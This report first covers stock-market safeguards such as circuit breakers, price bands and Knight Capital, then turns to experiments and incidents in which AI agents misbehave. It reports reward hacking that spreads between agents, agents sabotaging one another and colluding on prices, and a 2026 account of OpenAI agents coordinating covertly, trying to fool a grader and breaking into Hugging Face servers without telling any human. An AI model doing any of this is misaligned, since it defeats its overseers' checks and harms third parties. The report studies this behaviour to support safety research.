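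It is harder to tell whether the halts helped. The Working Group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm, since prices swung less after trading resumed. But the group consisted of the exchanges and their industry advisers, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, although investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The MIT economist Hui Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen may be right, but an unnecessary 15-minute pause does fairly little harm.

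### Price bands for single shares

The Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which the SEC approved in 2012, covers a case that a market-wide halt doesn't, when one company's shares collapse on a calm day. It blocks any trade in a large company's shares at a price more than 5% above or below their average over the previous five minutes. The limit is 10% for most smaller companies and 20% for shares priced between $0.75 and $3.

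Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25, so trades must take place between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, buyers have 15 seconds to take everything on offer at that price. If they don't, and the sellers don't cancel, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes. This range moves with the average, so a share that slides gradually can lose far more than 5% in a day without a pause. The plan is meant to catch sudden gaps between buyers and sellers while still letting prices fall on bad news.

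The plan's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower and the bands set off 1,278 pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. In *Evolving Equity Markets Require Constant Attention*, Aguilar (2015), then an SEC commissioner, noted that trading stopped more than once in 257 securities. He suspected that many trading programs had no instructions for rare events such as the auctions that restart trading. Some exchanges also allowed a fund to reopen only very close to its last price. If that price was unrealistic, the fund soon hit another limit.

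One cause was another safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange's practice of opening shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. Funds holding the unopened shares were already trading, so traders had to guess what those funds were worth. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all its shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the pauses to a burst of trading just as buyers and sellers withdrew. The SEC staff's figures, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, show that the quantity on offer near the best prices for these products fell by more than 90%.

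The late opening also kept the market-wide breaker from tripping. The S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for every stock that hadn't yet started trading in New York, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. At current prices, the shares in the index had fallen 8%, which was past the breaker's 7% limit. SPY, the fund that tracks the index, was back above its opening price by 9:40, so the failure did little damage that day.

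Exchanges have since fixed part of the design. When a share had no trade in its opening auction, the old rule set the day's first bands around the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from a sensible price. Most pauses happened in these shares, according to the SEC. Since July 2016, exchanges have set the first bands for these shares around the previous day's price.

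### Knight Capital and the check at the gateway

SEC Rule 15c3-5, from November 2010, places a check between trading programs and the market. Orders reach a US exchange through a broker, which must automatically reject any that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

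The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) shows why the position of the check matters. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was installing new SMARS code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

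Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. On the morning of 1 August 2012, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began sending orders with nothing to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

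From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody treated these as alerts. Once the market opened, managers could see a huge position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg on those as well.

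Knight's checks were on the systems that fed SMARS, where the 212 orders looked normal. The rule for when to stop was inside the program, and that rule had broken. A check between SMARS and the exchanges could have caught the problem without any information about Power Peg, just by comparing the number of shares Knight was trading with the number its customers had ordered.

A spending limit at the same point would also have worked. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The total reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average, so enforcing the limit would have stopped SMARS almost immediately. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. The loss limits that prevented crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulations were also outside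 the language model.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the accident happened, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied it. In their review, they had mostly confirmed that the existing checks worked and had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong.

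Knight could have ended this at any moment by disconnecting, so it was not a loss of control without a controller. A check at the gateway is still useful in an ecosystem because it caps how much one firm can add to a feedback loop, but it can't cap the loop as a whole. In August 2007 the funds had to sell to stay within their borrowing limits.

### Kill switches, tests and records

European rules go further into how firms build and run their programs. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and a supporting standard called RTS 6, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange. Since January 2018, firms have also had to test new algorithms away from the live market and check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Their monitoring must raise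 an alert within five seconds of a problem. If a program repeats a strategy more than a preset number of times, it must shut down until a person restarts it. This requirement might well have stopped Power Peg.

Testing finds faults in a single program more easily than it finds dangerous interactions between programs. In the 2010 flash crash, for instance, the strength of the feedback depended on how often other firms resold the same contracts. A kill switch only helps if somebody decides to use it. Knight's technicians could have disconnected SMARS, but they had no clear guidance on when to do so and tried to fix it while it was running.

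Aguilar cites a Financial Times report that high-frequency traders "unplugged and stopped trading" on the morning of 24 August 2015. Stopping was probably prudent for each firm, but because many stopped together, everyone else had fewer buyers.

The consolidated audit trail, another response to the Flash Crash, is a single database that tracks each order for US shares and options from its arrival to its execution or cancellation. Brokers have until the next morning to file their records, so the database can't stop a crash, but it helps investigators find out who did what. The joint report on the Flash Crash, written before the database existed, took almost five months. However, the audit trail leaves out futures, so it would not include the E-mini orders at the centre of a similar crash today.

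### The magnet effect

Traders who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) attributes it to investors who have borrowed money to buy shares. While the market is open, these investors can keep their debts under control by selling if prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, when bad news could ruin them, so they sell early as prices approach the level that triggers one. Each sale pushes prices closer to that level and gives the remaining borrowers more reason to sell.

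A breaker cuts the gain to zero once trading stops but may raise it just beforehand. The model also implies that price records from before a breaker was introduced understate how often it will trip, because traders then weren't rushing to trade ahead of a halt.

The most dramatic test was in China, which in January 2016 introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, those limits would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer.

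The first trading day was 4 January. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* puts the first halt at 1:12 p.m. and the end of trading at 1:33, so the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within a few minutes of the pause ending. On 7 January that took one minute, the broadcaster DW reported, and the whole trading day lasted about half an hour. The regulator withdrew the breaker that night. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, told reporters that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The main Shanghai index rose almost 2% the next day.

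China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, and hitting the second closed the market for the day. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day therefore had good reason to sell at once. The US breaker had the same fault in 1997, when its second limit was also close to the first and also closed the market for the day.

Two bad days don't prove that the breaker caused the falls, and Deng denied that it was the main reason. But other research also suggests that it contributed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts increased volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading settles on a fair price. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that reached their own daily price ceilings during the collapse.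 By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the index was within 3% of the breaker's limit, though the sample was small.

The American evidence is more evenly divided. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the earlier paper, compares its model with E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose faster the closer the market got. A magnet effect would produce this pattern, but prices would probably swing more on a day when the market has fallen 6%, with or without a breaker.

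On the other side, the WFE, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. But the March halts are weaker evidence about the magnet effect than this suggests, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had hardly any time to rush. Nobody has seen how US traders behave near the 20% limit, which should have the strongest pull because it is the only US limit that ends trading for the day, as China's 7% limit did.

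The magnet effect is probably real, but its strength depends on how the halt is designed. A short halt at a level that prices rarely reach gives people little reason to rush to trade before it. Chen recommends wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile, and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices.

### What the brakes depend on

Market safeguards rely on five conditions:

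1. A central venue. Traders have to use an exchange, or a group of exchanges with common rules, so a single message can stop almost everyone.
2. A quantity measured in real time. The S&P 500 index updates every second. When part of it was out of date in August 2015, the breaker failed.
3. Licensed participants. Brokers stand between trading programs and the exchanges, and regulators can identify, inspect and fine them.
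4. Legal authority to stop trading. An exchange can halt the market without asking the traders or showing that anyone did wrong.
5. Trades that the exchange can cancel. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts of March 2020 began.

Markets didn't start with all five conditions. The United States had no market-wide circuit breaker before 1988, and exchanges were still rewriting their procedures for reopening in 2020. Even with all five in place, the brakes work only on sudden events. The race to trade faster and the high prices that algorithms learned to set went on for years without triggering any limit, because no price jumped far enough.

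### What financial authorities have said about AI agents

Authorities have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, extended its work to agents in a 2025 report. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, the report identified gaps in how firms govern agents but did not propose controls detailed enough to build. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also warned that a model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. That December FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, warned that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them.

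Applying the old rules makes sense because a broker's check works the same way whether an order comes from a person, a fixed formula or a language model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* treats these checks as the outer limit on what an agent can do, but notes that they don't evaluate its intent. An agent that has learned to limit its trading to keep prices profitable, as Dou and colleagues' trading programs did, would send only small, ordinary orders that would all pass the checks.

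Firms themselves seem poorly prepared. In the paper's sample of 100 large US money managers, 75 disclosed in regulatory filings that they used AI, and only 24 of those reported a formal policy for governing it. Some of the other 51 may have a policy they didn't mention.

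## Experiments on how behaviour spreads among AI agents

Most checks that markets place on trading programs cover one program or firm at a time. An AI agent can pass such a check and still behave very differently once it sees what other agents have done. Several experiments in 2026 measured how large this difference can be and examined what keeps bad behaviour from spreading.

### Reward hacking

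Much of this work concerns reward hacking, which means passing the check that scores a task without doing the task as intended. AI companies train models partly on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The grade depends only on whether the tests pass, so a model that finds a way around them earns the same reward as one that writes the program as intended.

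Telling a model not to cheat may make little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes a test in which the cheating rate was 80%. Adding "Please do not cheat" left it at 80%. When the instructions said to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

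Every agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so correct code would fail and an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could hand in correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, into teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The record was empty in the first round, so the agents had no example to copy, but 33% still cheated.

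A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which simply described the grading rule that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents working without it.

Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record and varied their number.

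| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so not every language model copies the cheats it sees.

These experiments do not show that any one company's models are safe. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat and then showed their code to other models. When shown ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the more easily copied of two cheats about 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 used it less than 1% of the time. However, GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could try again.

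### Rejection and warnings

Rejecting cheats had a surprisingly weak effect on copying. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test that.

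Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When the record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat, which named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. Once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The cheater's recommendation made almost no difference. When it endorsed its method in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 when it said nothing.

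Cheating also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes; the figures were then 39% and 32%.

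### Was the gain above 1?

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could choose whether to cheat.

On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, roughly the output of four of the 12 networks.

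Vaid doesn't calculate a gain, but the figures from the first problem allow a rough estimate. Suppose that all the cheating in each round came from cheating in the round before, and that it grew by the same factor *g* each time. Then

11% × *g*³ = 30%

and *g* is about 1.4. At that rate cheating would keep growing until there were few honest agents left to convert.

The first assumption is doubtful. At most six of the 191 agents in each network (about 3%) could see the planted cheat in the first round, so most of the 11% who cheated must have done so without seeing an example. Seeing other agents fail may have been enough to prompt them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest submissions fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

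Suppose instead that 8% of agents start cheating by themselves in every round. The share cheating is then 8% plus the gain *g* times the previous round's share. To go from 11% to 30% in three rounds, *g* has to be only about 0.9. At that gain, cheating that began with a single agent would eventually die out, but the share could still rise toward 80% because more agents start by themselves each round. If fewer than 8% started by themselves after the first round, the gain would be between 0.9 and 1.4. The data are therefore consistent with a gain either above or below 1.

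The estimate also holds only for this arrangement of agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gain as the number of agents that receive an affected agent's work, multiplied by the chance that each adopts its behaviour. Vaid chose six neighbours. With three, the gain would be roughly half as large, while a code library that thousands of agents read could make it far higher. Wu and colleagues warn that testing one agent's reaction isn't enough to determine the gain, because the gain also depends on how long agents stay affected and which agents they contact.

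The difficulty of the task matters too. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, each agent saw *k* submissions that had passed the tests. When cheats are rare, the gain is

*g* = *k*θ/*u*

where θ is the chance that an agent passes by cheating after seeing one cheat among the *k*, and *u* is the chance that it solves the task when it sees none. Honest solutions hold back the spread because they take up places in the next agent's set of examples. With five examples and a θ of 10%, the gain is about 0.6 if agents solve 80% of tasks, but about 1.7 if they solve only 30%.

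The experiments broadly fit this. Across all tasks, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats as work passed from agent to agent. On harder tasks, one kind of cheating increased among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro even after the original cheater had left, while the code picked up more persuasive comments justifying it. Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no honest solution could pass, so they probably make cheating seem to spread more easily than it would in ordinary programming.

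### Copies that make the same choice

Agents don't have to see each other's work to behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of correlated behaviour among copies of a Claude model. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Agents writing short fiction with no guidance on the subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, asked to make something impressive, more than half the agents built one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

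This is harmless in a writing workshop but not when agents share something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking more often makes sense for one agent but not when every agent does it, as with the car chargers that all switched on at 2 a.m. A limit on requests per agent, which many web services already use, might well have prevented the problem.

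Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. The matching alone is weaker evidence than the explicit deal, because fierce competition can also lead sellers with identical costs to the same price. How far the price stays above cost is a better test of collusion.

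Agents were much worse at passing on useful information. In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. An agent that notices a cheat is in a similar position, because it has to speak up and the others have to believe it over the apparent consensus.

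### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each instruction was harmless, but the three copies couldn't all succeed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model, agents soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference. Without being asked, they shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own software, and some wrote malware that copied itself. The endings differed a good deal between models.

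| Model | How the conflict ended |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | In most runs one agent won by force or the conflict never ended |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most runs settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours; in some, one agent won by force, then gave back access and agreed to a truce |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force |

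In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up. In many of the truces, agents realised that they had conflicting orders, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. One agent running Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden program).

The Mythos 5 result is good evidence that agents with incompatible goals can stop escalating. However, Anthropic warns that greater ability doesn't reliably bring better coordination, since the Mythos models were often quick to lock others out before they made peace. Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting the users who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest for the best-performing version of the program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent had privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

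### A swarm looking for software flaws

A swarm is a large group of AI agents that interact as peers. Anthropic gave a swarm of 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects.

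Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The swarm also used more tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), 27 million compared with 6.5 million. It found about ten flaws per million tokens, while the independent agents found about three.

About half the flaws the swarm found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the areas both methods covered, it judged their cost per flaw comparable. The swarm's main advantage therefore seems to have been its freedom to choose where to search, although its agents also built tools and specialised. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would find more than either alone. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

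Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had swarms build a fantasy game, where the parts had to fit together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but finished few, often because the changes conflicted. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms avoided conflicts by having each agent rarely edit another's code. Only Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still completed most of its changes, though all the finished games were bad.

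### When the spread was easy to stop

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that bad ideas were much easier to contain than Vaid's results might suggest. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to others. They created mind viruses by having a language model repeatedly rewrite messages and keeping the versions that spread best.

In one test, agents met in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, so a message could survive only in files they had saved. Agents that saved it in the file they read at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. A message tends to spread when each carrier passes it to more than one other agent on average, which requires meeting about two others at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

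A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's instructions, stopped the spread almost completely. It still worked when the researchers tried to evolve messages that could get past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Agents with work to do were less likely to spread an idea, often because they got distracted and forgot. On a simulated social network, the method produced no message that spread successfully without help from conventional malware. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at mind viruses, none of them very successful.

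Anderson's less comforting reading, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, is that the failures may partly show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among agents in practice. Anderson wrote the paper after OpenAI agents had organised themselves through a hidden message board. Papadopoulos and colleagues themselves call their set-ups somewhat artificial.

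A bigger difference from Vaid's work may be that a mind virus has to include a request that agents copy it, which makes it look suspicious and gives a warning something definite to describe. The cheats in Vaid's networks contained no such request and spread because they worked, even though every agent's instructions already forbade them. The warnings that helped in those networks named the particular faulty test, which somebody had to notice first. A general warning therefore protects well against ideas that include a request to be passed on, but probably less well against a useful shortcut.

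### How much does this resemble research?

Vaid's tasks were short, with each agent limited to 20 actions. A research project can last for weeks, which allows time for somebody to repeat an experiment or discover that a test is wrong. Honest success is also rarely impossible in a real project. All of Vaid's experiments used the same kind of faulty programming problem, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results can't show how often cheating would start in a working laboratory.

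Like the agents in the experiments, agents in automated AI research depend on automatic scores and build on work that earlier agents accepted. Research problems are also often hard, so honest solutions may be scarce, which raises the gain in Hu and colleagues' formula.

A real population would probably be more varied, and Anthropic expects agents with different histories and underlying models to behave less alike than its copies did. A model that reliably reports cheats, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, could slow the spread of cheating through a mixed group, but only if the other agents paid attention to its reports.

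Group size could change the results in either direction. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly stronger in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect of size is nonlinear and varies by model. Results from 256 agents may therefore not predict how thousands would behave.

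Research agents often start afresh from written notes, and in Vaid's experiments doing so removed most of the carry-over from one problem to the next. A shared code library isn't reset in this way, so a cheat that gets into it stays until somebody finds it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

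## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026

The largest known case of behaviour spreading among AI agents was an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. About 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

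The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models under investigation. The investigators say that it made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing. The totals are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The explanations of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

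### Impossible tasks and a shared channel

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break into the program and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could install software from the same internal store, which linked them. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes there for others, and asked for help.

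Most of the agents that found the resulting message board were stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents with more time to work were more likely to join the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Much of their work over the next four days went into trying to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by just submitting its flag.

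This is an unusually harmful case of correlated behaviour. Agents running the same models read the same paper and drew the same wrong conclusion, and newcomers then learned it from the board as an established fact.

### How the group grew

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Growth was already slowing, as only 23 new agents joined in the second three hours.

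Much of the later growth came from agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, many of which also found the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 each. The rising total is a poor measure of the gain because it combines agents that joined because of other agents with those that joined because OpenAI had just started them.

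### Division of labour

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before its run ended. The founder handed its notes to this successor, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). To avoid duplicated effort, the successor assigned agents to three main projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading.

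Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

The agents also invented rules for working together. They named an owner for each shared resource, asked one another to hold off, and vetoed plans. Some conventions took more than one attempt. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent independently had the same idea, because the main message list had become too long, and this time the practice spread. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing keys so that others could verify their messages.

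The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The recruiters also approached agents that had already seen their flag. These agents called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the imaginary grader to fail them whatever they did.

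One agent volunteered to try something that might permanently crash its environment, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. It gave in after others told it to go ahead, reasoning that its own chances were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed a way of sending information back to the group after finishing a task decided not to try it, because doing so might spoil its own result.

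Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism toward peers, and the agents' reasoning often supports that. They shared discoveries freely, even when they had nothing to gain. But many of the volunteers wrongly thought they had little to lose, when any agent with its flag could have submitted it and passed. Because they misunderstood the grader, the incident doesn't show how much these agents would knowingly give up for the group.

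### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the grader worked. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent made one of the company's servers return internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board.

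The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By about 4 p.m. UTC on 11 July, the agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and most of the board's traffic was about the attack. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Some of them took part only briefly. They were also far from typical of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, most of which never joined the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so these agents may have been especially easy to persuade.

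The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed this as social engineering. The first agent obeyed, but both carried on with the attack.

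No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents (less than half a per cent) that considered it. Some noted that they had no obvious way to report the problem, but they didn't look for one. The early warnings that slowed cheating in Vaid's networks had no real counterpart here.

### Did the group have a controller?

No person directed the agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big], the coordinator that might seem to have directed them, sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. These figures are rough because the investigators had to combine two ways of counting assignments.

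It also did not lead the attack. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and assigned agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, although its run ended soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. The attack's main coordinators included JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on the company's servers.

Assignments also don't explain why most agents joined. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, but the gap is large. Most agents seem to have read about the breakthrough and decided for themselves that it might help.

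The strongest evidence that the coordinators mattered is that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after they stopped. At around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 of the agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped.

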